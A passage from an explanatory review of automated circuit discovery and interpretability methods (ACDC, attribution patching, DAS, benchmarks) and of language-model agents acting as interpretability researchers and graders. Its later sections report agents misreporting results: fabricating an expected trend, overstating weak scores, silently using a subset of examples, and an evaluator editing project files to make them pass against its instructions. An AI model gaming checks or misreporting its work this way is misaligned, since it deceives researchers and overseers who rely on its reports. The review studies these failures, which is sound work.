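Causal scrubbing needs a hypothesis to test, but researchers can use the same swaps to look for one. They start at the output and replace the activations of one attention head or MLP at a time with activations from another input. The components whose replacement hurts performance most are the important ones. They then repeat this with the components that feed into those, and work back to the network's input. In the toy network, replacing what D receives from A or B would raise the loss on some inputs, while replacing what it receives from C would not. The search would therefore drop C and follow A and B back to the first two numbers.

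A person supplies the behaviour, the dataset and the graph, and the increase in loss serves as the score. The search shows that A matters, but not that A checks whether a number is above 3. It would also have to test different ways of grouping inputs to show that.

### Searching with gradient descent

Redwood's generalised version of causal scrubbing, in which each swap has a probability, can search for such groupings. Suppose the toy network receives (5, 1, 7), where the answer depends on A, and the algorithm may replace A's 5 with any number j from 0 to 9, with probability p_j. The expected loss is

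E[loss] = Σ_j p_j · loss_j

where loss_j is the loss after replacing 5 with j. This changes smoothly with the probabilities, so gradient descent can shift probability away from replacements that do damage, such as 1 and 2, and towards harmless ones, such as 8. The numbers above 3 could end up grouped together without anyone having thought of that threshold.

However, a hypothesis that only replaces 5 with 5 can also achieve the lowest loss. The search therefore needs to reward specific hypotheses as well as low loss, and Redwood had not worked out how to do this.

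Redwood could combine two ordinary hypotheses by allowing a swap only if both hypotheses allow it. Combining probabilities is harder. If two hypotheses each give a swap a probability of 0.1 for the same reason, the combination should probably give it 0.1 too. If their reasons differ, the combination should give it a lower probability, but no one can tell from the numbers alone which case applies. An adversary who adds details to a hypothesis needs this kind of combination.

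A third problem affects any search that relies on the score. Ignoring a correlation inside a network sometimes makes the scrubbed network perform better, as with the hash-guessing model. People who write hypotheses by hand may rarely run into such cases, but an optimiser will search for whatever raises the score. Redwood therefore didn't expect to get true explanations just by searching for hypotheses that reproduce the measured performance.

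### ACDC, edge by edge

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, turns the backward search into a fixed procedure. The user chooses a graph, a metric, a threshold τ, a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour, and a matching set of corrupted prompts that don't.

1. It runs the network on the corrupted prompts and stores every activation. At this point the circuit is the entire graph.
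2. It takes one edge that leads into the output node and replaces the activation on that edge with the stored one. Everything else still runs on the original prompt.
3. It measures how far the predictions are from those of the intact network.
4. If the removal has increased this distance by less than τ, the edge stays out of the circuit for good and keeps its corrupted activation in all later tests. Otherwise the algorithm restores it.
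5. Once it has tried every edge into the output node, it moves back to the next node.

The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t P(t) · ln(P(t) / Q(t))

where P(t) is the probability that the intact network gives to the next token t, and Q(t) is the probability that the circuit gives to it. The divergence is 0 if all the probabilities match, and grows as they differ.

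Conmy and colleagues explain in an appendix how ACDC relates to causal scrubbing, which inspired it. Every circuit that ACDC considers is a very simple causal scrubbing hypothesis, in which each path through the network either matters or doesn't. A component that matters keeps its own activation, as if every detail of the input were important to it. All the unimportant paths take their activations from the same corrupted prompt, so ACDC never has to treeify the network, and each test is quick.

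ACDC's search starts from the hypothesis that everything matters. The threshold lets it move on from this hypothesis by allowing a small loss of accuracy for each edge it removes. Because ACDC considers only simple hypotheses, it can never propose that A passes on only whether a number is above 3. Conmy and colleagues suggest using ACDC for a first, coarse search and causal scrubbing for more detailed claims about the result.

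Removing edges for good makes the order of the tests important. The toy network's D is an OR gate, since it outputs "yes" if at least one of A and B does. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer that computes an OR gate as

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. They tested it on one prompt for which x and y are both 1, so the output is 1. When ACDC sets x to 0, the output is still 1, because y is enough, and the algorithm discards x. If it then sets y to 0 as well, the output drops to 0, so it keeps y. The circuit it returns contains only one of the two inputs, and testing them in the opposite order would have produced the other one. Conmy and colleagues write that there are many easy fixes, but consider it more important to find out which failures occur in real language models.

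### Comparing ACDC with people's circuits

The main test of ACDC was whether it could recover five known circuits. Three came from language models and performed the tasks about John and Mary, the years of wars, and Python docstrings. In the docstring task, a model must continue a description of a function with the name of the function's next argument. The other two were small programs compiled into transformers.

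For each threshold, Conmy and colleagues calculated the share of the known circuit's edges that ACDC found and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. They summarised the results for all thresholds as an area under a curve, which is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing. They did the same for two earlier methods. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to switch off, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by an importance score based on gradients. ACDC had the largest area on three of the five tasks, but its results depended heavily on the metric and the corrupted prompts.

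The docstring task shows how much the choices matter. The logit difference in the table is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for wrong ones, so a negative value means the model favours a wrong name on average.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, using KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
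| ACDC, using logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| People's circuit, all connections between its 8 heads | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| People's circuit, selected connections only | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, using KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The test treated the 37-edge circuit as the correct answer, although that circuit doesn't do the task. The researchers who proposed it had guessed which connections were important and had no software to check. ACDC with the higher threshold found a similar circuit that performs about equally badly. The 98-edge circuit performs much better than either, and also beats the eight fully connected heads while using about a fifth as many edges. Agreement with earlier researchers is therefore a weak measure of success, and Conmy and colleagues concede that their "ground truth" isn't fully reliable.

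The 258-edge circuit has a higher logit difference than the model it is supposed to explain. This can happen because some components make the correct answer less likely, so a circuit performs better without them. In the circuit for the sentence about John and Mary, ACDC found none of these negative heads when it used the logit difference, and found them only at very low thresholds when it used the KL divergence.

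The graph that a person chooses also limits what ACDC can find. One attention head in the docstring model does two jobs at different positions in the text. Researchers who studied it by hand noticed this because they treated each position separately. ACDC ran on a graph with one set of nodes for the whole head, which made the search faster but hid the distinction between the two jobs.

To check whether the algorithms find circuits that don't exist, Conmy and colleagues scrambled a model's weights so that it could no longer do its task. An algorithm should then fail to find a circuit for that task. HISP and Subnetwork Probing still partly matched the original model's predictions, particularly when they replaced activations with zeros, so they seem somewhat more prone to this error than ACDC.

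ACDC has also helped researchers study behaviour that nobody had explained before. GPT-2 Small tends to continue "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". In the circuit that ACDC found, much of the relevant information passes through an MLP at the word "is". ACDC gave the researchers a much smaller graph to study, but they still had to work out what its parts did by examining which words the attention heads attended to and doing further experiments on the path through "is".

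### Estimating all the ablations at once

ACDC has to run the network at least once for every edge it tests. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects of all these ablations from two ordinary runs, one on the original prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, and a backward pass. The backward pass is the part of training that calculates how much a small change in each activation would change the result. For an edge e, the estimate is

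change in metric ≈ (e_corrupted − e_original) · ∂L/∂e

where L is the metric and ∂L/∂e is its slope at the original activation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, calculate this for every edge, rank the edges by the size of the estimate and keep the top k. The user supplies the same things as for ACDC, except that k replaces the threshold.

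The KL divergence doesn't work as the metric here. It can't be negative and is 0 when nothing has been ablated, so it is at its minimum at the original activations, where every slope is 0. Syed and colleagues used task-specific measures instead, such as the logit difference.

They compared this method, *edge attribution patching*, with ACDC on the three language-model circuits from the earlier test. It best matched the circuits people had found on two of the tasks, and ACDC did best on the third. This is surprising because the estimates are poor. On the docstring task, they accounted for only 27% of the variation in the effects of real ablations (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large as the real effects.

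The estimate goes wrong because it assumes that the slope stays the same from the original activation to the corrupted one. Suppose that moving a proportion λ of the way changes the metric by 2λ − λ². The slope at the start is 2, so the method estimates a total change of 2, but the curve flattens and the actual change at λ = 1 is only 1. Syed and colleagues found curves that flatten like this for the edges with the largest errors they examined.

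If a method approximates ablation badly but agrees with people's circuits better than ablation does, this may be because the circuits contain mistakes. Syed and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their evidence. They recommend running the fast method first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. This combination did better than the fast method alone on the docstring task.

A later version uses *integrated gradients*, which averages the slope at several points between the two activations. In the example, the slopes at λ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are 1.8, 1.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, and their average is 1, the exact answer. This takes a few more passes, but the number of passes still doesn't depend on the number of edges. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, the change was intended to make the resulting circuits more faithful.

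*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) applies this version to a language model that isn't a transformer. It moves all activations towards their corrupted values together, then looks for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a chosen level of performance. Moving them together also helps with OR gates. When x and y are both 1, the slope for each is 0, so basic attribution patching misses both. If x and y fall together, the output starts to drop once both are below ½. The average slope for each input is then ½, so both get equal credit.

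Even with these improvements, the algorithms don't show what the edges mean, which the paper on Mamba calls the major downside of automated circuit discovery. They return a list of connections, perhaps with a number for each. This list corresponds to the model's side of an explanation, without a hypothesis graph that computes anything.

### Searching for a known variable

In *distributed alignment search* (DAS), a person writes the hypothesis graph, and the algorithm looks for the activations that play the role of one of the graph's variables.

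A variable need not have a neuron of its own. Suppose a is 1 if the first number is above 3 and 0 otherwise, and b is the same for the second number. A network might store both in two neurons with the values

h₁ = a + b  and  h₂ = a − b

The network is running on an input with a = 0 and b = 1, so the neurons hold (1, −1). An experimenter wants to change a to 1 by swapping in neuron values from an input with a = 1 and b = 0, for which the neurons hold (1, 1). Swapping the first neuron changes nothing, since it is 1 for both inputs. Swapping the second gives (1, 1), which changes b as well as a.

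DAS finds new axes for the activations. Here, it would rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees:

u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = √2 · a  and  v = (h₂ − h₁)/√2 = −√2 · b

Now u depends only on a. In the rotated coordinates, the two sets of activations are (0, −√2) and (√2, 0). Replacing the first coordinate gives (√2, −√2), and rotating back gives (2, 0). These are the activations for a = 1 and b = 1, so the swap has changed only a.

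In a real network, the rotation isn't known in advance, so the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one. It performs interchange interventions and compares the network's outputs with those the hypothesis graph predicts. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the errors, while the network and the hypothesis graph stay fixed. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

The user must provide the hypothesis graph and choose which layer and text position to examine. In the original method, the user also decides how many of the rotated coordinates the variable occupies. *Boundless DAS* learns this number during training by selecting coordinates with soft boundaries that gradient descent can move.

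In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu and colleagues used boundless DAS to study how Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, decides whether an amount of money lies between two limits. A hypothesis graph with two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit, fitted the model well, even when the researchers changed the inputs and the wording of the instructions. Alpaca is far larger than GPT-2 Small, but the task was simple enough that people could write down a few plausible algorithms and test each one.

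*HyperDAS* (2025) automates more of the search. A second neural network receives a description of the concept, picks the positions in the text where the model might store it, and constructs the subspace to swap. Researchers don't have to train a separate search for each candidate position, but they still have to know which concept to look for. The method also introduces a new risk, discussed in the paper, that such a powerful search could insert information into the model instead of finding what is already there.

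### Repairing a hypothesis that works on some inputs

DAS often finds a location with a middling score, such as an IIA of 78%. This could mean that the network stores the variable imprecisely on all inputs, or that it stores it precisely on some inputs and not at all on others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for telling these cases apart and using the failures to improve the hypothesis.

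The procedure first discards inputs on which the network gets the task wrong, then uses DAS or a similar method to find a location for the variable. It swaps activations between pairs of inputs in both directions and, if both results match the hypothesis, connects the two inputs in a diagram. A group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected is a "bucket" on which the hypothesis holds. Finally, the procedure trains a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, which helps show what the inputs in a bucket have in common.

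In their main example, GPT-2 Small learns to calculate

output = (p and q) or r

where p, q and r each depend on whether certain tokens in the input match. Li and colleagues begin with a hypothesis that contains only the final output. DAS finds a nearly perfect location for it at the end of the calculation, and an earlier location with an IIA of about 78%.

Suppose the earlier location stores only r. If the input that supplies the activation has r = true, the network's answer after the swap is "true", as predicted. That happens half the time. Otherwise, the network's answer depends on whether p and q are both true in the original input, while the prediction depends on whether they are both true in the other one. Each has a probability of ¼, so they agree with probability (¾)² + (¼)² = 0.625. The expected IIA is

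½ + ½ · 0.625 ≈ 0.81

which is close to the measured value.

In one bucket, p and q are never both true, so the output is r, and the location passes because it only needs to store r. In the other, p and q are always both true, so the output is always "true" and a swap should change nothing. Swaps between the buckets often fail, which shows that the hypothesis needs a separate variable for "p and q".

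Li and colleagues add this variable and repeat the process. DAS finds a good location for it, and also an earlier, imperfect one whose buckets depend on p. The researchers conclude that the network first combines p and q and then brings in r. Tests of the network's ordinary behaviour could not have ruled out the formula (p or r) and (q or r), because it gives the same output for every input.

This comes closer to discovering an explanation than searching for a predefined variable does. But people supplied the task and knew that p, q and r were sensible terms for describing the buckets. On a less familiar task, it could be much harder to see what the inputs in a bucket have in common.

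The method also reproduced a result that earlier researchers had found by hand. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a language model with about two billion parameters, read ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?". According to the hypothesis, the model finds the position of the relevant statement in the list and then looks up the name there. Only 24% of the input pairs passed in both directions. The algorithm put questions about the first three statements and the last one in the good bucket, and questions about the middle six in the other. The earlier researchers had also found that the hypothesis worked at the ends of the list and failed in the middle.

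Li and colleagues then trained two classifiers to recognise inputs on which the hypothesis holds. One used only the statement's position in the list, and the inputs it selected had an IIA of 90%. The other used features that a separate algorithm had extracted from the model's activations, and the inputs it selected had an IIA of 98%. The boundary therefore depends on more than position, although the features don't give people a simple rule.

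A third example is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that stores the language spoken in a city, separately from facts such as its country and continent. The best location they found had an IIA of only 14.3%. Bucketing produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. But swaps within a group shouldn't change the answer, because the language is the same, so a location with no effect would also score highly. The low score for swaps between languages is much better evidence of whether the location stores language, and Li and colleagues conclude that it fails to represent language in general.

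They describe their method as a structured search over programs, since people choose the task and candidate hypothesis it starts with. Most of their hypotheses have a single variable. With several variables, small errors can add up and leave no large bucket in which everything works.

### Networks whose circuits are known

Circuits identified by people are an unreliable standard, so researchers also test search algorithms on networks built to contain a known circuit. *Tracr* is a compiler that turns a program written in a simple language, RASP, into the weights of a transformer. The ACDC experiments used two networks compiled with Tracr, one that reverses lists and one that calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". Every part of a compiled network has a documented purpose, but the weights are quite different from those that training usually produces, so a method might do well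 on compiled networks and fail on ordinary ones, or the reverse.

*InterpBench* (2024) tries to make the networks more realistic by training new transformers to implement the circuits of compiled ones. It uses a stricter form of interchange intervention training that penalises parts outside the chosen circuit for contributing to the answer, which the original procedure allows. When the researchers ablated the components, they found that the stricter method produced the intended circuit even in cases where the original didn't.

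Of the collection's 86 transformers, 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a circuit for the sentence about John and Mary. The researchers used an initial set of 16 compiled circuits to test ACDC, two versions of Subnetwork Probing, and edge attribution patching with and without integrated gradients. They also checked that circuit discovery methods behave similarly on these networks and on naturally trained ones. This makes the test more relevant, although the circuits still come from short programs people wrote.

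*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compares methods on four tasks and five models. It tests circuit discovery and the search for variables separately.

- For circuit discovery, a method submits circuits of several sizes or a score for each component. The benchmark measures how faithfully circuits of each size reproduce the model's behaviour and calculates the area under the resulting curve. Nobody has to choose a single threshold, so a method can't win merely because its designers found the best value for one task.
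- For variables, a method submits a location and a way of translating the activations there into separate features. The benchmark changes the variable and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

Attribution patching and methods that learn which components to switch off did best at finding circuits. DAS did best at finding variables. Sparse autoencoders, a popular technique for splitting activations into interpretable features, produced features that did no better than individual neurons. DAS has an advantage here because the variable is its training target, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without that target.

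*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes further improvements from a public competition on the same benchmark. Participants found better circuits by combining the results of several methods and by excluding components whose effect on behaviour was unstable. They located variables better by allowing nonlinear translations, including ones computed by small neural networks, whereas DAS allows only a rotation. A nonlinear translation can detect variables that no rotation would separate. But if the translation does more of the computation, a high score is weaker evidence of what the network itself does.

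### The work that remained manual

The process that Sharkey and colleagues described in their 2025 review was still largely manual. Search algorithms had automated one part, eliminating irrelevant components. With DAS, people have to do the interpreting before the search begins, because someone must propose the variable.

The bucketing method has since automated part of revising a failed hypothesis, at least for small problems. Its algorithm finds the inputs on which the hypothesis fails, and a classifier helps describe them, but a person decides which variable to add.

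Networks with known programs also let researchers test the labelling of components separately from the search for them. *InterpBench* is well suited to this because the original program specifies both where each component is and what it does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* adds written descriptions for 163 components in 84 *InterpBench* circuits. In this benchmark, a language-model agent receives the finished circuit and has to work out what each component does.

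## Language models as interpretability researchers

A language model, unlike a search algorithm, can describe in words what an attention head does, design an experiment to test the description, run the code, and revise the description if the result is unexpected. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and agents can check many claims by intervening on the model.

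The idea dates from 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-4 the texts that most activated a neuron and had it describe what they had in common. Other researchers later did the same for large collections of features from sparse autoencoders. In this work people still chose the experiments, and the language model only interpreted the results. As Haklay and colleagues recount, Shaham and colleagues then built an agent that designed its own experiments and used the results to refine its hypotheses. The agent studied vision models, generating and editing images to see what a neuron responded to.

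### Describing a single feature

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, a recent system of this kind for language models. One part searches for features that distinguish groups of prompts, such as Spanish text from text in other languages. Another part explains a feature by starting with an initial description, writing 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, running them through the model, and revising the description where its predictions were wrong.

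InterpAgent ranks the competing descriptions on seven measures. A language model scores the descriptions on four of these, for instance by guessing from the description alone which texts activate the feature. The agent can also change the feature's activation and observe the effect on the output, but this test is optional and by default doesn't affect the ranking. A description can therefore rank first because it predicts when the feature is active, without any evidence of what the network uses the feature for.

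In one example, the first description was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The revised versions added that the feature responds to informal French. Across many features, a revised description ranked first in 83% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 64% with GPT-4o mini. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take this as evidence that revision helps. But each original description was ranked against up to four revisions. With four revisions, one of them would rank first 80% of the time by chance if all five descriptions were equally good. The two better results are close to that figure, and the third is below it. Revision clearly helped with the French feature, but the win rates don't show that it helps in general.

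### Explaining circuits built from known programs

Explaining a circuit is harder because its parts work together. The circuits in the benchmark from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* are small, with two components each on average and ten at most. Besides the list of components, the agent receives five examples of inputs and outputs, but nobody tells it what the task is. For each component it has to choose one of five roles and write a sentence about what the component does:

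- an *indicator* detects a property of the current item;
- a *mapper* transforms each item separately;
- a *combiner* merges two or more signals;
- an *aggregator* summarises information from several positions, for example by counting;
- a *router* copies information from one position to another.

It must also describe the task that the whole circuit performs.

The researchers' own agent, HyVE, works on one component at a time. It observes the component, proposes a hypothesis, then plans and runs an intervention to test it. If it decides that the evidence refutes the hypothesis, it proposes another, up to three. It receives the list of five roles only at the end, so that the list can't influence its hypotheses.

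### One run, from behaviour to verdict

One of the networks reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For (c, x, a) it outputs 0, ½ and ⅓. Its circuit consists of an MLP in the first layer and an attention head in the second. HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, examined the MLP as follows.

1. **Observation.** It wrote code to compare the MLP's output for different letters. The outputs for "x" and for other letters were about 2.65 apart, while those for the other letters were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart from each other.
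2. **Hypothesis.** It proposed that the MLP records, at every position, whether the current letter is "x".
3. **Experiment.** It replaced the MLP's activation for an "x" with the one for a "c", and then did the reverse. The effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 corresponds to a complete switch.
4. **Verdict.** It read these numbers and decided that they supported the hypothesis. Its instructions were to choose "refute" if a result was ambiguous.
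5. **Explanation.** It labelled the MLP an indicator, which is correct, and later described the whole task correctly as calculating a running fraction.

The attention head in the same network attends equally to all positions so far and averages the MLP's answers. An agent's account of the head was only partly right. The agent claimed that the head attends mainly to positions with an "x" and turns them into a running fraction. It planned to replace the head's output with its average and see how the network's outputs changed. This could show that the head is needed, but not which account is right, because the head is needed under both.

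### Scores and typical errors

A program can check the role labels, but the written answers have to be read and graded. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each graded every component description as wrong, partly correct or correct (0, ½ or 1) and every task description as right or wrong. The lower of the two grades counted.

| Model running HyVE | Correct role | Component description (0–1) | Correct task description | Code that ran without error |
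|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role scores overstate how well the models identify roles. In this benchmark, all attention heads are aggregators or routers, and all MLPs have one of the other three roles. A rule that calls every attention head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would get 104 of the 163 components right, or 64%. Qwen barely beats this rule, and its component descriptions are mostly wrong. Even the best models' descriptions, which score just under 0.6, omit or misstate a lot.

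Most of the errors occurred during testing. On a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations. People rated how well each planned experiment tested its hypothesis, from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 scored 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. But almost half of GPT-5.4's code failed, often because of ordinary programming mistakes such as arrays of the wrong shape, so many of its good plans produced no evidence. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis.

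Removing the testing stage lowered the share of correct task descriptions from 83% to 69% for Gemini and from 75% to 65% for Claude, but by only three points for GPT-5.4. The researchers also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It described the task correctly as often as HyVE did on the same circuits, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. It relied on observation in 12 cases, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. A correct task description is therefore poor evidence that an agent has studied the mechanism.

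The researchers also tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. They deliberately included components that look important but hardly affect the answer. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right. Gemini, which had described the most tasks correctly on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that merely correlates with the answer for a cause.

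The loop worked best on one of these heads. Claude first proposed that the head was a main carrier of the third number. Removing the head didn't reduce accuracy, so Claude rejected that hypothesis and proposed that the head was a backup. It then removed the head together with two others that carry the same number, and accuracy dropped more than when it removed only those two. ACDC can miss this kind of redundancy.

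### Where a formal test could give the verdict

In the run with the letters, code produced the numbers, but the model that had proposed the hypothesis interpreted them. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) could have replaced that judgment. The hypothesis graph would have a yes-or-no variable for each position, recording whether the letter is "x", and an output giving the fraction of yes answers so far. For (c, x, a) the answers are no, yes and no. If an experimenter gives the first position the MLP's activation for an "x", the answers in the graph become yes, yes and no, and the graph's predicted outputs are 1, 1 and ⅔. The swap counts as a success if the network gives those outputs, within some tolerance.

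A similar swap would expose the mistake about the attention head. If the agent is right, the head should attend mostly to the first position on (x, c, a). One could run the model on (c, x, a), where the first letter is not an "x", but use the head's attention weights from (x, c, a). By the agent's account, the head should then mostly read a "no", and the final output should fall well below ⅓. If the head just averages, the weights are the same for both inputs and the output stays at ⅓.

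Causal scrubbing would not make this swap when testing the agent's account, because it only makes swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. It could test the rival hypothesis that the letters don't affect where the head attends. That hypothesis would pass, which would show the agent's extra claim was unnecessary. A test using IIA would reject the claim directly if it included swaps of the attention weights.

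*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that such experiments usually require a fully specified hypothesis graph. HyVE judges each component before working out what the whole circuit does, so it has no such graph at that point. It could write one as a short program at the end, and another program could then calculate the score. Someone would still have to check that the graph matches the written explanation, and an agent that kept revising until it passed would be testing repeatedly on the same data.

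HyVE has functions for interchange interventions, but the language model chooses whether to use them and interprets the results. None of the agents described here uses IIA or causal scrubbing's score as its final judgment of a hypothesis, and no other published agent appears to.

### Recalled circuits and uncertain human answers

The obvious way to evaluate an agent is to have it explain circuits that people have already explained. Haklay and colleagues did this with six circuits from published papers. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received the components and 20 prompts and could examine attention patterns, replace activations and see which words an intermediate result favoured. In each round it wrote three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments. It used these tools about 14 times per component, then grouped components with similar functions. GPT-5 compared the agent's explanations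 with the published ones.

The agent often agreed with the published explanations, but a much simpler system did about as well. That system gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one step. The agent's extra experiments may have added little. Haklay and colleagues stress another possibility, that comparing final answers doesn't measure how carefully a system tested them.

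Claude may also have known some of the answers in advance. Without running any experiments, it could give the number and function of each attention head in the GPT-2 Small circuit for the sentence about John and Mary. GPT-5, the grader, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations used different terms from those in the original paper. For another circuit, which it had not clearly memorised, Claude could still guess roughly the right algorithm. Researchers who don't test for prior knowledge could easily mistake recall or a good guess for a discovery.

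To find out how much Claude relied on the evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with a shuffled copy:

(1 − α) · real results + α · shuffled results

Claude's performance dropped substantially once α exceeded 0.7, where α = 1 means completely shuffled results. It therefore did use the evidence, since even complete shuffling would have made little difference if it were only reciting. At lower values the noise had hardly any effect. Claude may have recognised the pattern despite the noise, or filled the gaps from memory.

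Testing models on networks that nobody has explained in print is a better safeguard against recall. Partly for this reason, HyVE's benchmark uses networks trained to implement small programs and leaves out the circuit for John and Mary. Its Llama-3-8B circuit was published after the reported training cutoffs of the three models tested on it. These choices make recall less likely, though models may still easily guess common programs, such as counting and sorting, from examples.

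Published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete, in which case an agent loses marks for a correct answer. Known programs help with this problem too. The "previous-token head" that often attends elsewhere was discovered because Haklay and colleagues' agent disagreed with the published label. In a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, both of their systems also found heads that didn't consistently fit the published description.

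Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a measure that needs no human answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they exchanged the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it copies. They used the average change in output as the distance between the heads. In a good grouping, heads are close to others in their own group and far from the rest. A *silhouette score* measures this on a scale from −1 to 1.

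For the John and Mary circuit in GPT-2 Small, the human grouping scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random ones scored −0.28. On a circuit that completes acronyms, the agent's best run scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the human grouping. In four of the five circuits tested, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the human ones. The scores come from intervening on the network and require no judgment by a person or a language model. But they only measure which heads belong together, and a correct group can still have a false description. Haklay and colleagues present this work as a proof of concept.

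### Convincing reports of failed experiments

The interpretability company Goodfire uses agents in its own research and reports some successes. When it asked one to find interesting features in Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, the agent found a feature for ribosomal RNA that human researchers had also reported. But Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes the agents as consistently biased towards optimism. One agent couldn't download a dataset and proposed to draw a figure with the trend it expected to see. Others described a weak score as "meaningful signal", emphasised the one input in a hundred that worked, or accepted a perfect result that came from a bug.

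Reading the final report is often not enough to notice this. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an evaluator that also inspects and reruns the code. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects: ten in which an agent replicated published research, ten in which an agent investigated an open question, and ten carried out by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility problem, and 80% had a coherence problem, such as a conclusion that didn't follow from the results.

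In one replication, an agent studied the circuit for the sentence about John and Mary and concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. But the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published conclusion. In a project on questions that have no answer, removing the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. In a third project, the agent calculated its main score on the first 20 examples without saying so.

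A fixed threshold for how much performance a circuit must retain would have ruled out the first conclusion without judgment. But no such threshold would have revealed the 20 examples, because the score itself was calculated correctly. Finding them required comparing the code with the report.

Three of the researchers checked the same projects by hand, which took 2.2 hours per project on average. The evaluator took under half an hour for projects by agents and about an hour for those by people. It found 67 of the 87 problems the human reviewers found, and 51 they missed. The comparison favours the evaluator somewhat, since it ran three times and a problem counted if any run reported it, whereas only one person reviewed each project. The benefit of running the code is clearer, since a version that could read only the final report agreed with the human reviewers far less often.

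In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files so that the project would pass, although its instructions forbade this, and it sometimes played down negative evidence. Bai and colleagues largely stopped this by restricting its access to the files and tightening its instructions. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that the tools to evaluate such evaluators don't exist yet.

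Goodfire has a second agent review the first agent's work, sometimes using a different model, and reports that GPT-5 found an error in an experiment that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Goodfire still considers human review the main bottleneck. It also suggests running several agents on the same question and treating agreement as replication. This helps catch random mistakes, but agents based on the same model may well make the same mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a related argument about automated safety research more broadly. Its main concern is systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, so the results look compelling and create false confidence. Such errors could occur even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

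### Language models as graders

Language models can favour their own writing, which matters if the same models produce and grade explanations. In the HyVE study the effect was small. GPT-5.4 accepted 73% of its own task descriptions, while Gemini accepted 67% of them. Gemini accepted 90% of its own, while GPT-5.4 accepted 85% of those. Because the study used the lower of the two grades, neither model could raise its own score alone.

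Two models may still miss the same errors, so the researchers compared the models' grades with those of people who didn't know which model had written each description. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was good, at 0.76 for component descriptions and 0.80 for task descriptions.

The graders agreed much less on whether a planned experiment tests its hypothesis. Kappa was 0.44 between the models and the people, and 0.37 between the people. Agents most often go wrong on this question, and neither kind of grader answers it reliably. A formal test can also help most at this step, because causal scrubbing and IIA derive the experiment from the hypothesis.

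The safeguards also cover only the final answers. During a run, HyVE's model evaluates its own hypothesis, and no second model checks that evaluation.

### Evidence from research agents in general

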